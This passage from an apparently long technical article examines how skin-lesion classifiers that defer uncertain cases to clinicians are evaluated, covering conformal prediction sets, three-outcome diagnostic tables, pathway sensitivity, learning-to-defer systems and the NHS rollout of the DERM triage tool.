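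The smallest classes may have too few accepted images to confirm that coverage meets the 95% threshold. With OpenAI's CLIP on ISIC 2019, worst-class coverage was 95.4%. If the worst class was dermatofibroma, with at most 91 accepted images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. On PAD-UFES-20, BiomedCLIP accepted only about 354 of 2,106 images. If it deferred melanomas at the average rate, it accepted about nine of the 52. Even if all nine were covered, the lower limit of the Wilson interval would be 70%.

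Akhtar and Tanveer refer readers to the supplement for Wilson intervals, but it contains only bootstrap intervals for differences between methods. On ISIC 2019, the interval for CALCoDe's advantage over LCP-VLM in worst-class coverage is 8.7 to 12.9 percentage points. On PAD-UFES-20, it runs from 1.3 points in LCP-VLM's favour to 0.7 in CALCoDe's. All the intervals were calculated with fixed thresholds, so they don't show how the results would vary if a different random split of HAM10000 supplied the two dozen dermatofibromas for calibration.

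ISIC 2019 is also only partly external, because both it and HAM10000 include images from the same Vienna hospital. The study reports only total coverage, not coverage by hospital, so readers can't tell whether the results depend on the Vienna images.

Searching for duplicates would also be sensible whenever a test combines ISIC collections. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) cites an analysis that found 1,940 images that appear in at least two of the segmentation datasets from the 2016, 2017 and 2018 ISIC challenges. PAD-UFES-20 does not have the shared-hospital problem, but its results are not very informative because nearly all the sets were full.

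The ISIC 2019 test set also contains 2,212 images with a diagnosis outside CALCoDe's list (the 2,047 unknowns and the 165 squamous cell carcinomas). A gate should defer all of them. Akhtar and Tanveer define separate deferral rates for listed and unlisted diagnoses, but their tables give only the combined rate.

The combined deferral rate still limits how many images with unlisted diagnoses the gate could have deferred. With OpenAI's CLIP, the gate deferred about 593 of the 8,238 images. Even if all 593 had unlisted diagnoses, it accepted at least 1,619 other images with unlisted diagnoses, or 21% of all the images it accepted. With BiomedCLIP, it deferred about 1,672 images, which could include anywhere from none to 76% of those with unlisted diagnoses. The coverage figures exclude images with unlisted diagnoses, while the informative rate counts a shortened list for such an image as a success.

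### Finding fragile diagnoses without data from the new clinic

CALCoDe uses only HAM10000 images to decide which diagnoses need protection. Sharma and Dutta found that source data of this kind barely predicted which classes would fail on drawings of everyday objects. It seems to predict failures much better on skin lesions, at least for BiomedCLIP. The table shows coverage with an ordinary localised method, without class protection or deferral.

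| Diagnosis | HAM10000 test images | ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Benign keratosis | 83.0% | 86.1% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 94.1% | 96.5% |
| Melanoma | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Naevus | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Dermatofibroma | 100% | 98.9% |
| Vascular lesion | 100% | 99.0% |

The same two diagnoses have coverage below 90% on both datasets, and the rank correlation between the columns is about 0.88. Class frequency would have been a worse guide to which diagnoses have low coverage, because dermatofibromas and vascular lesions are the rarest in HAM10000 but have high coverage here. This supports Akhtar and Tanveer's choice to look at coverage instead of class size.

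However, coverage of actinic keratoses was already poor on HAM10000 and no worse on ISIC 2019, so the shift did not cause this failure. Validation on data from the original clinics can reveal this kind of failure, but Sharma and Dutta's results concern classes that start to fail only after the images change. They also found that only about 30% of the worst classes were the same across their models, so a list of fragile diagnoses made for one classifier may not apply to another.

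CALCoDe's tests provide little evidence about such new failures. LCP-VLM, which has no class protection, already reached 95% worst-class coverage with all four models on PAD-UFES-20 and with OpenAI's CLIP on ISIC 2019. Class protection could therefore make up a shortfall in only three tests, all on ISIC 2019, which shares a hospital with HAM10000. Akhtar and Tanveer don't report which diagnoses CALCoDe flagged, so readers can't compare them with the diagnoses that later had low coverage.

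Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that without assumptions about the shift, no method can use only labelled source images and unlabelled new ones to guarantee coverage for each class while avoiding needlessly long prediction sets. Suppose a new clinic sends many images of an unfamiliar kind. Either all or none of them might be actinic keratoses, and the unlabelled images would look the same in both cases. To guarantee coverage if they all are, a method has to include actinic keratosis in the prediction sets for many of these images, which makes those sets needlessly long if none are.

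The effect of separate class cut-offs depends on how the new data differ from the original data. Han and colleagues compared a single cut-off with separate class cut-offs, both computed on the original data. On corrupted photographs, separate cut-offs raised average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 56% to 71%. When a system for recognising human actions was applied to recordings from another dataset, coverage in the weakest tenth stayed near zero. In a shift from sketches to photographs, separate cut-offs raised coverage of the worst class from 46% to 62%, but they lowered coverage in the weakest tenth from 87% to 78% and nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets.

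A new clinic can use its own labelled cases instead of guessing, but it needs many of them for a firm guarantee. Suppose it wants 95% coverage for each of seven diagnoses, with 95% confidence in all seven cut-offs at once. Under Han and colleagues' formula, it needs at least 110 cases of each diagnosis for every cut-off to be finite. For comparison, the whole HAM10000 dataset contains only 115 dermatofibroma images.

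In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a second model on recent labelled cases to predict where the old classifier will fail. Their method guarantees only average coverage, but it focuses the protection on failures that have occurred at the new site.

### Akhtar and Tanveer's reading of the limits

Discussing PAD-UFES-20, Akhtar and Tanveer say that a layer added after training cannot separate diagnoses that the underlying model has not separated. They treat near-full prediction sets as a sign that the model, the list of diagnoses or the clinical evidence needs revision, and they don't count high coverage under these conditions as a successful deployment.

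They are more positive about ISIC 2019, where they think the models keep enough information for class protection to work without putting all seven diagnoses in every set. Some sets are indeed smaller, but 79% of accepted images still receive all seven diagnoses, so the success is modest. The actinic keratosis result is stronger evidence for class protection than the eight-out-of-eight score.

Akhtar and Tanveer also acknowledge that dividing the labelled data into separate parts leaves fewer rare cases for calibration. They suggest pooling related diagnoses, calibrating on several sites and recalibrating as clinicians confirm more diagnoses. They also suggest that when the model cannot tell individual diagnoses apart, it could answer "benign" or "malignant" instead of listing all seven. However, the lymph-node results show that two classes can be just as hard to separate. They recommend that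 future trials measure how long clinicians take to review deferred cases and what they decide, because a fixed cost per deferral reflects neither.

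## Counting deferred cases and the clinicians who read them

A deferred lesion still needs a diagnosis, and a missed melanoma does the same harm whether the classifier or a clinician missed it. Accuracy on accepted cases excludes deferred lesions. If a gate accepted only the ten most obvious naevi each day, this accuracy would probably be 100%, but clinicians would make almost all the diagnoses. To judge whether a gate is safe, a clinic also needs to know which lesions the gate deferred and how many of them clinicians diagnosed correctly.

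### Three outcomes against the true diagnosis

Studies of diagnostic tests usually report a table with two rows, for positive and negative results, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. Sensitivity is calculated from the column of patients with the disease, and specificity from the other. A gate adds a third row for deferred cases. The table sorts the 1,000 lesions from the earlier example this way, with "melanoma" as the positive result.

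| Outcome | Melanoma | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Negative | 8 | 776 | 784 |
| Deferred | 24 | 176 | 200 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

There are four common ways to handle the deferred row, and they give very different results.

| Deferred cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50% (8/16) | 99.0% (776/784) |
| Counted as positive | 80% (32/40) | 80.8% (776/960) |
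| Counted as negative | 20% (8/40) | 99.2% (952/960) |
| Counted as errors | 20% (8/40) | 80.8% (776/960) |

The intention-to-diagnose principle requires every patient who took the test to stay in the calculation, whatever the test returned. Leaving out deferred cases violates this principle, and the strictest way to apply it is to count them all as errors.

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, examined how the measured accuracy of coronary CT changes when unreadable scans are counted as errors instead of left out. Of the 120 eligible studies, which handled unreadable scans in many different ways, only 26 gave enough detail to calculate accuracy both ways. Schütz (2013) gives the pooled results in his dissertation on the same work, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*. Sensitivity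 was 98.2% without the unreadable scans and 92.7% with them. A positive scan multiplied the odds of disease by 9.1 without them and by only 4.4 with them. A later meta-analysis, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, also counted every non-diagnostic scan as an error.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that counting unreadable scans as errors is too harsh. If the chance of an unreadable scan depends on whether the patient has the disease, but not on what the scan would have shown, then the readable scans are a fair sample of patients with the disease and of patients without it. Leaving out the unreadable scans therefore gives the right sensitivity and specificity. In simulations with 10% of results missing, counting the missing results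 as errors understated both measures by about 12% of their true values, while leaving them out gave nearly exact estimates.

A confidence gate breaks that assumption by design, because it withholds answers that look likely to be wrong. In the example, leaving out the deferred cases gives a sensitivity of 50%. This figure doesn't reflect the classifier's own sensitivity, which is 70%, or the care that patients receive.

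Counting deferred cases as errors doesn't describe that care either, since clinicians will recognise some of the 24 melanomas. But it gives a lower limit on the share of melanomas the clinic would find, which is 20% if clinicians missed all 24. If they recognised all 24, the share would be 80%.

### What the reporting guidance asks for

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives manufacturers non-binding recommendations for tests with two possible results. If a test can return any other result, the usual performance measures do not directly apply, and discarding the extra results will probably bias those measures.

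One option that the FDA suggests is to report two sets of figures, first with the equivocal results counted as positive and then with them counted as negative. For the example, these are the second and third rows of the table above. The FDA also asks for

- the number of people the study planned to test, tested, analysed and left out,
- the number of ambiguous results for each true diagnosis,
- separate results for each site and relevant patient group,
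- fractions as well as percentages, with 95% confidence intervals.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, separate two kinds of inconclusive result. If a technical fault spoiled the test, repeating it may help, and researchers should report these cases separately, with the cause. If the test worked but the result fell between positive and negative, a repeat will usually give the same result, so it belongs in the three-row table. For a skin clinic, a blurred photograph is the first kind and a sharp photograph with a low confidence score is the second. If a gate defers both, researchers should report them separately, because retaking the blurred photographs could remove some of the deferrals.

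Shinkins and colleagues illustrate the difference with a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, in which 15% of results were inconclusive. When these were excluded, 99% of patients with a positive scan had cancer. The figure fell to 58% when they counted inconclusive scans as positive, because those patients would also have needed a camera examination of the bladder.

The same reasoning applies to a gate if clinicians read every lesion that the classifier calls melanoma as well as every deferred one. The 80% in the table is then the share of melanomas that reach a clinician. If a positive result leads straight to excision, the table needs a separate row for deferrals.

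STARD, the main reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes an item on how indeterminate results were handled. The EQUATOR Network's page on this item, *15. Indeterminate results*, quotes a study that counted an indeterminate result as negative when the patient turned out to have appendicitis. Across 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies, Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of the studies reported inconclusive and missing results adequately. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to AI tests and calls for more detail on the data, the AI system and possible bias between patient groups.

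These recommendations make deferred cases visible, but they mostly concern the test itself. To find out what happens to patients, a study also has to record the clinicians' diagnoses.

### Sensitivity of the whole pathway

A melanoma can be found in two ways. Either the gate accepts it and the classifier recognises it, or the gate defers it and a clinician recognises it. Let a be the share of melanomas that the gate accepts, s_A the classifier's sensitivity on those, and s_D the clinicians' sensitivity on the deferred ones. Then

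pathway sensitivity = a · s_A + (1 − a) · s_D.

In the example, the gate accepts 16 of the 40 melanomas and the classifier recognises half of them. If clinicians recognise 85% of the other 24, the result is

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.71.

The pathway therefore finds about 28 of the 40 melanomas. Clinicians who read all 1,000 lesions with the same sensitivity would find 34.

Clinicians find 20.4 of the deferred melanomas on average, compared with 20 for the classifier. The 200 reviews therefore raise the average number of melanomas found only from 28 to 28.4, which is almost no benefit for patients with melanoma. If clinicians found fewer than 20 of the deferred melanomas, deferral would lower the total.

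The assumed 85% is probably too high if it comes from ordinary cases, because the gate tends to defer lesions that are hard to diagnose. The table shows how the result changes.

| Clinicians' sensitivity on deferred melanomas | Melanomas found, of 40 | Pathway sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.4 | 56% |
| 70% | 24.8 | 62% |
| 83% (20 of 24) | 28 | 70% |
| 85% | 28.4 | 71% |
| 95% | 30.8 | 77% |
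| 100% | 32 | 80% |

Suppose clinicians would find 34 of the 40 melanomas if they read every case, but do better on the 16 that the gate accepts, finding 15 of them. They would then find only 19 of the 24 deferred melanomas, and the pathway would find 27 in total, fewer than the classifier finds alone.

Even perfect clinicians cannot raise the pathway's sensitivity above 80%, because they never see the eight melanomas that the gate accepts and the classifier misses. Clinicians read the deferred lesions either way, so the pathway differs from having them read everything only in how the accepted lesions are handled. Unless a lighter workload makes clinicians more accurate, the pathway finds more melanomas only if the classifier recognises more of the accepted ones than clinicians would. Here the classifier recognises 8 of the 16 accepted melanomas, while clinicians with 85% sensitivity would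 recognise 13.6 on average.

The formula also shows why studies should report how many cancers the gate deferred. When Khan and Ahmad's gate deferred 10% of cases, it could have deferred from 46 to 507 of roughly 904 melanomas. If clinicians recognised 85% of the deferred melanomas, pathway sensitivity would be 90.5% with 46 deferred and 87.5% with 507 deferred, compared with 86.2% without a gate.

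Benign lesions can give the opposite result. Suppose clinicians correctly identify 90% of the benign lesions they read, whether or not the gate deferred them. The next table compares three ways of running the clinic.

| | Classifier alone | Gate and clinicians | Clinicians read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed melanomas | 12 | 11.6 | 6 |
| Benign lesions called melanoma | 48 | 25.6 | 96 |
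| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 96.3% | 89.8% |

The pathway with the gate has the highest overall accuracy, but it misses nearly twice as many melanomas as clinicians who read every case. Reporting pathway results without a breakdown by diagnosis would therefore hide this problem, just as reporting accuracy on accepted cases does.

The earlier threshold example counted one review as equivalent to 0.3 unnecessary excisions. With that weighting, this gate is never the best option. If a missed melanoma counts as fewer than 58 unnecessary excisions, using the classifier alone is best, and above 58, having clinicians read every case is best. A better gate, or clinicians who do better on the deferred lesions, could change this.

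All these calculations require the true diagnosis of accepted lesions. The FDA's guidance allows researchers to apply the definitive test to a random sample and adjust the estimates. A random sample of 200 of the 784 accepted "benign" lesions would contain about two of the eight melanomas. But the 95% interval for the number of melanomas among all 784 would then run from about 2 to 28, so a small sample gives an imprecise estimate.

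### A simulated team in 2019

In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) made an early attempt to measure how well a classifier and clinicians diagnose skin lesions together. They trained a network on HAM10000, ran it ten times per image with Monte Carlo dropout, and deferred the images with the highest entropy. Its accuracy was 83.6% on all test images, 90% after deferring 25% of them and 95% after deferring 40%.

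Mobiny and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that dermatologists would correctly diagnose between 60% and 80% of the deferred images, but no dermatologist read them. Assuming 80% for experienced dermatologists, the network and dermatologists together reached almost 90% accuracy with about 35% of cases deferred. The network was more accurate alone than with beginners, who were assumed to be 60% accurate.

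If the network's accuracy is 83.6% overall and 90% on the three quarters of images it accepts, it must be right on about 64% of the deferred quarter. Deferral therefore improves the team's accuracy only if the dermatologist exceeds 64% on those images. Mobiny and colleagues acknowledge that deferred images may be harder than average and that they did not account for this. If an experienced dermatologist's accuracy fell from 80% to 64% on these images, the gain would disappear.

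They also conclude that the team would save 65% of the physician's time. This calculation treats every image as taking the same time to read, which is doubtful if the gate sends clinicians the hard ones.

The team's result in the simulation is available only for all diagnoses combined. For the network alone, deferral improved accuracy among accepted cases for five of the seven diagnoses, but not for melanoma or dermatofibroma, where entropy was not reliably higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The team's 90% could therefore come largely from naevi, which make up two thirds of HAM10000.

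### Learning when the clinician is right

An ordinary gate looks only at the classifier. In learning to defer, the gate also estimates how likely the clinician is to be right about each image. If errors are equally harmful and a review costs c on the same scale, it can follow Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule and defer when

P(clinician right | x) − c > P(classifier right | x).

Suppose the classifier has a 60% chance of being right about lesion A and a 75% chance on lesion B, while the clinician has a 55% chance on A and a 95% chance on B. A confidence gate defers A first. A gate that also uses the clinician's chances leaves A with the classifier and defers only B, where review raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points.

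Such a gate learns from images with two labels, the true diagnosis and a clinician's reading made without knowing it. Public skin-lesion collections supply the diagnosis but generally not the reading. The shortage is worse for rare diagnoses. If the training data contained 23 dermatofibromas, of which clinicians recognised 18 and the classifier 14, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the gate would have little basis for preferring either. Estimates of clinicians' accuracy are also specific to those who made the readings, so they can become outdated when staff change.

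CoDoC, which researchers at Google published in 2023, needs less data because it leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses past cases read by clinicians to learn in which ranges of the classifier's confidence score to rely on the classifier and in which to defer to a clinician. The researchers tested it retrospectively on breast cancer screening and on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, where it reduced false alarms without missing more disease. But a rule based on the score alone treats all lesions with the same score alike, so it cannot learn that clinicians are better at one rare diagnosis than another.

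Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, go further and let the classifier and clinician decide together. Their system, PecMan, is designed to work equally well for different patient groups. On HAM10000, it uses one prediction model specialised for men and another for women. A gating network uses the image to select any combination of the two models and the clinician, and another network combines their answers. The user sets a minimum share of work for the models. PecMan needs patients' sex during training but not in use.

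Zhang and colleagues measured each system's AUROC for detecting malignant images, averaged over all acceptance rates. PecMan scored 97.6%. LECODU, an earlier system that can also combine the two opinions, scored 94.6%, and a plain classifier scored 91.3%.

With half the cases handled by the models alone, Zhang and colleagues report that 14.6% of images were "wrong" deferrals, meaning that images of men went to the model for women or the reverse. This figure does not count cases sent to a clinician unnecessarily. Another 34.7% of images went to the model for the patient's own sex, so about three in ten of the images handled by a model went to the "wrong" one. This did little harm because each model also performed adequately on the other sex.

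The clinician in these tests was a simulation that gave the right answer 98% of the time and made its mistakes at random. Zhang and colleagues present this as a simplification for comparing systems, but it removes most of what learning to defer is meant to exploit. If the clinician is equally reliable on every image, there is no pattern of errors to learn, and by Jitkrittum and colleagues' result the classifier's confidence is enough to decide when to defer. PecMan's advantage in this test must therefore come mainly from its better models and from combining opinions.

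Almost any deferral also looks good if the clinician is right 98% of the time on every lesion. In the running example, this clinician would recognise 23.5 of the 24 deferred melanomas on average, raising pathway sensitivity to 79%.

Zhang and colleagues grouped the seven diagnoses into benign and malignant, so their results are of little use for judging performance on individual diagnoses. They count 1,438 malignant images, almost exactly the combined number of melanomas and actinic keratoses in HAM10000 (1,440). The 514 basal cell carcinomas would not fit into that total, so they appear to have been counted as benign. If so, a system that confidently classified every basal cell carcinoma as benign would have scored well on those images.

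Combining opinions also raises a practical problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' sample cases, the clinician called a lesion malignant, but PecMan's combined answer was benign, which was correct. Even so, few clinics would send that patient home based on a program's output when a doctor had called the lesion malignant, so some of the measured gain might be lost in practice.

### How clinicians respond to a deferral

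The simulations assume that clinicians read a deferred lesion just as they would read any other. In practice, they may know that the system was uncertain about it and may also see the system's top-ranked diagnosis, either of which could change their answer.

Mobiny and colleagues write that when computer aids were used earlier in radiology, some doctors ignored useful advice and others trusted the program too much. In one study they cite, radiologists with a computer aid had lower sensitivity than those without one, because they relied on the program to find abnormalities.

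In 2022, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested how people respond to deferral messages. Participants judged wildlife-camera images that an AI system had deferred. The researchers varied whether participants knew about the deferral and whether they saw the system's prediction. Accuracy improved when participants knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction. Seeing an unreliable prediction may make people more likely to repeat the system's mistake, while knowing about the deferral may make them look more carefully.

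That experiment used everyday judgements about animals, so it does not show how dermatologists would respond. They have more training and may learn from experience how often deferred lesions are malignant. In the running example, 12% of deferred lesions are melanomas, compared with 4% of all lesions. A dermatologist who noticed this might call more deferred lesions malignant, which would raise sensitivity but also cause more unnecessary excisions.

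The effect on patients could be considerable because the gate defers 60% of melanomas, so every 10 points of sensitivity that clinicians gain or lose on deferred lesions changes pathway sensitivity by 6 points. A study could measure this by giving the same deferred lesions to three comparable groups of clinicians. One group would see no message, another would see a notice of the deferral, and the third would see both the notice and the classifier's answer. The study should also include accepted lesions, or the readers will soon realise that every case is difficult.

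A short prediction set might remind a clinician of an actinic keratosis they would otherwise have overlooked, or it might stop them from considering diagnoses outside the set. CALCoDe's sets often contain all seven diagnoses, so they are unlikely to do either.

### What summary measures hide

Researchers often reduce a gate's performance to one number so they can rank many systems. The usual metrics differ in how they weight errors by the classifier's confidence.

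AURC averages the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted cases, across coverage levels. A confident error counts heavily because the gate accepts it early, when it has accepted few other cases. Jeremias Traub and colleagues argued in 2024 that AURC gives such errors too much weight. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of accepted cases before averaging. The error rate at a fixed deferral rate uses only one point on the risk-coverage curve.

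The table shows how much a single error adds to each measure in a test of 1,000 lesions, depending on where the error falls when the lesions are sorted from highest to lowest confidence.

| Rank of the error | AURC | AUGRC | Selective risk with 20% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 0.39 points | 0.10 points | 0.125 points |
| 500th | 0.07 points | 0.05 points | 0.125 points |
| 900th | 0.01 points | 0.01 points | 0 |

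Moving an error from 500th to 20th place multiplies its contribution to AURC by nearly six, doubles its contribution to AUGRC and leaves the selective risk unchanged. AUGRC is easier to interpret than AURC. Normalised versions of AURC make scores easier to compare but do not show how many errors remain.

None of these measures takes the diagnosis into account. Melanomas make up 4% of the lesions in the example, so if the classifier missed all 40 instead of 12, its overall error rate would rise only from 6% to 8.8%. A gate can also improve its figures by deferring the rare class. If it deferred the 16 accepted melanomas and instead accepted 16 benign lesions that the classifier had got right, the selective risk would halve to 1%. Whether this helped or harmed patients would depend on how many of the melanomas clinicians recognised, which selective risk does not measure.

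Mobiny and colleagues proposed a measure called uncertainty accuracy, which is the share of all cases that are either right answers accepted or wrong answers deferred. It is 82.8% in the example but would be 94% with no deferral, so a clinic that maximised it would stop using this gate. The score is lower with deferral because the measure penalises deferring a right answer as much as accepting a wrong one.

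Measures of the whole team depend on the assumed clinician. PecMan's closest rival on HAM10000 was FairDi, a classifier that never defers, which scored 95.9%. Zhang and colleagues calculated that score by drawing a line between FairDi's AUROC and the simulated clinician's, so half of it comes from a clinician who took no part in FairDi's decisions.

For a rare diagnosis, a more useful single number is the share of all its cases that are accepted errors. In the example, this is 20% for melanoma. This share determines the highest possible pathway sensitivity, and its denominator stays at 40 when the threshold changes. Sensitivity among accepted cases is calculated from only 16 melanomas, and a stricter threshold would leave even fewer.

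### A minimum results table

A study of a gate should report at least the figures in the table below. The values shown are for the example and use the earlier assumptions about clinicians, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

| | Benign | Melanoma | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Deferred | 18% (16–21%) | 60% (45–74%) | 20% (18–23%) |
| Accepted and wrong, share of all cases | 0.8% (0.4–1.6%) | 20% (10–35%) | 1.6% (1.0–2.6%) |
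| Accepted and wrong, share of accepted cases | 1.0% (0.5–2.0%) | 50% (28–72%) | 2.0% (1.2–3.2%) |
| Average set size, accepted cases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full sets, accepted cases | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deferred cases that clinicians got right | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Right at the end of the pathway | 97% (96–98%) | 71% (56–83%) | 96% (95–97%) |
| Right if clinicians read everything | 90% (88–92%) | 85% (71–93%) | 90% (88–92%) |

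In a real study, the table would have one column for each diagnosis and another for diagnoses outside the classifier's classes. If the system returns prediction sets, the pathway rows need a stated rule for what happens after each kind of set. Blurred or missing photographs should be counted separately. The study should also report how many clinicians read the deferred cases, how experienced they were, and whether they knew that the system had deferred those cases.

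The last two rows should come from the same lesions, ideally with a different clinician reading each lesion in each arm so that nobody remembers it from the other. The separate intervals for melanoma overlap, but a paired comparison uses only the lesions on which the two approaches disagree. In the example, clinicians would recognise about seven accepted melanomas that the classifier missed, and the classifier would recognise about one that the clinicians missed. If the two approaches were equally sensitive, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Forty melanomas are therefore too few to establish even a 14-point difference in sensitivity.

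## Assessing and monitoring a gate in clinical use

Test results show how a gate would have handled past patients, but not whether staff at a new clinic can take usable photographs, how dermatologists will react to the gate's answers, or whether its error rate will stay the same. A clinic can find out in stages, giving the gate more responsibility only after the previous stage has gone well.

| Stage | Who decides about the patient | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to stop |
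|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Clinicians, in the past | With every threshold locked, accepted errors for each diagnosis stay below a preset limit | The gate meets the limit only after someone tunes it on the test images |
| External test | Clinicians, in the past | The same locked gate meets the limit at sites that supplied no training or calibration images | One site, camera or patient group fails, even if the average passes |
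| Silent running | Clinicians, who don't see the gate's output | On consecutive local patients, errors stay below the limit and staff could handle the deferrals | The gate would have accepted too many cancers as benign, or rejects too many photographs |
| Supervised use | A clinician, who checks every case the gate would accept | Enough checked cases with confirmed outcomes, and few cancers among them | Cancers exceed the limit, or reviewers begin to agree out of habit |
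| Limited autonomy | The gate for an agreed group of lesions, clinicians for the rest | Audits and follow-up keep confirming the error rate | Misses exceed the limit, or the software, camera or patient mix changes |

A clinic might tolerate at most one cancer per 200 lesions that the gate accepts as benign. To show at 95% confidence that the gate meets this limit, the clinic would have to check 598 accepted lesions and find no cancers, or about 950 and find only one. If it checked only 100 and found none, the true rate could still be 3%.

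Silent running is the last stage at which clinicians diagnose every lesion without the gate's influence. It is also the easiest way to learn how often the gate fails for practical reasons. A gate with a new network, threshold or camera counts as a new gate and should go back to this stage or an earlier one.

### A gate in Thai eye clinics

In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how 11 clinics in Thailand began using the company's system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system had matched specialists' accuracy on stored photographs, and it did not grade any photograph below a set quality. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs.

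Many of the clinics had no room dark enough for good eye photographs. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were readable. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling and taking another day off work.

The strict quality rule probably kept accuracy high among the accepted images, but it made screening harder in a fifth of cases. Running the system silently in the clinic for a few weeks would have revealed this problem, which a retrospective test on good photographs could not have shown. Cameras and internet connections have improved since then, but blur, hair or a slow connection can cause the same problem in skin clinics.

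### How DERM works and what NICE has decided

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) is a skin-lesion classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics. Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) use it to sort urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and it can discharge patients without a dermatologist seeing them.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes how DERM classifies skin lesions. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, and DERM returns one of seven labels, from melanoma to benign. It chooses the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if another is more likely. For example, DERM labels a lesion "melanoma" if it crosses the melanoma threshold, even if it is probably a harmless keratosis.

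A patient is eligible for discharge only if DERM labels every lesion benign. In effect, the gate accepts only benign labels and defers the rest, so a silent failure is a cancer that DERM labels benign. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, patients with a benign result receive advice to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes. When DERM is used autonomously, this advice is the main check on the result.

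The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, at first wanted more research before any NHS use of DERM (*AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, draft guidance, 2024). A resolution panel later decided that NICE's committee had not followed the institute's framework for early assessments. In May 2025, NICE conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. Under NICE's *Recommendations*, hospitals can pay for it from core NHS funds.

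NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. But it moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology, in which dermatologists read photographs remotely, from "essential" to supporting evidence. The essential evidence gaps are now DERM's effect on workload and its accuracy on black or brown skin. Under its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), NICE may withdraw the guidance if data collection falls behind.

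NHS England advises new sites to consider starting with a second read, in which a clinician checks DERM's results, and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence". NICE suggests a second read for "an agreed number of interactions", but neither body gives a number. Thomas and colleagues propose a firmer condition, that DERM should meet its sensitivity targets for more than six months at two or more sites.

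Use of DERM is growing quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that DERM will go live from this autumn at all 18 NHS trusts (hospital organisations) in the South East, a region of 9 million people. Another 25 trusts in England already use it.

NICE's draft also covered Moleanalyzer pro, which NICE notes is designed for use only with a dermatologist's review. It therefore saves time only if it helps dermatologists review cases faster or refer fewer patients, but they have a chance to catch its mistakes. DERM removes this review for some patients, so no dermatologist has a chance to catch its mistakes in those cases.

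### Published results for DERM

The table gives sensitivity and specificity for skin cancer. The first two rows come from company studies that appear in NICE's *Committee discussion*. The third comes from *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, in which Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital in North West England.

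| Study | DERM: sensitivity, specificity | Compared with | Comparison: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | 96.0%, 45.0% | Dermatologists, face to face | 93.8%, 77.4% |
| DERM-005 | 94.0%, 73.3% | Teledermatology | 97.0%, 71.9% |
| Earnshaw and colleagues, biopsied lesions | 95.3%, 21% | Dermatologists' first diagnosis | 88.5%, 61% |

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but noted that neither company study tested for equivalence. In DERM-005, the 95% interval for DERM's sensitivity runs from 84.7% to 98.1%, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

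The 88.5% for dermatologists in the last row is misleadingly low. It counts only the first diagnosis on the biopsy request, but the dermatologists had found all these lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, so in practice they had caught every cancer in the calculation.

DERM gave the exact diagnosis for 28.6% of the biopsied lesions, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists, partly because it is designed to report the most dangerous plausible diagnosis. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that wrong labels could sway the dermatologist who sees the patient next, and suggest replacing the specific diagnoses with "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

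According to Skin Analytics' own monitoring figures, as reported by Stanciuc, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. A rule that called every lesion benign would be right 94% of the time, since NICE reports that 6% of urgent referrals have confirmed skin cancer. Skin Analytics also says it has found more than 25,000 cancers. If that is 98% of the total, DERM has labelled about 500 cancers as something else, although second readers may have caught some of them.

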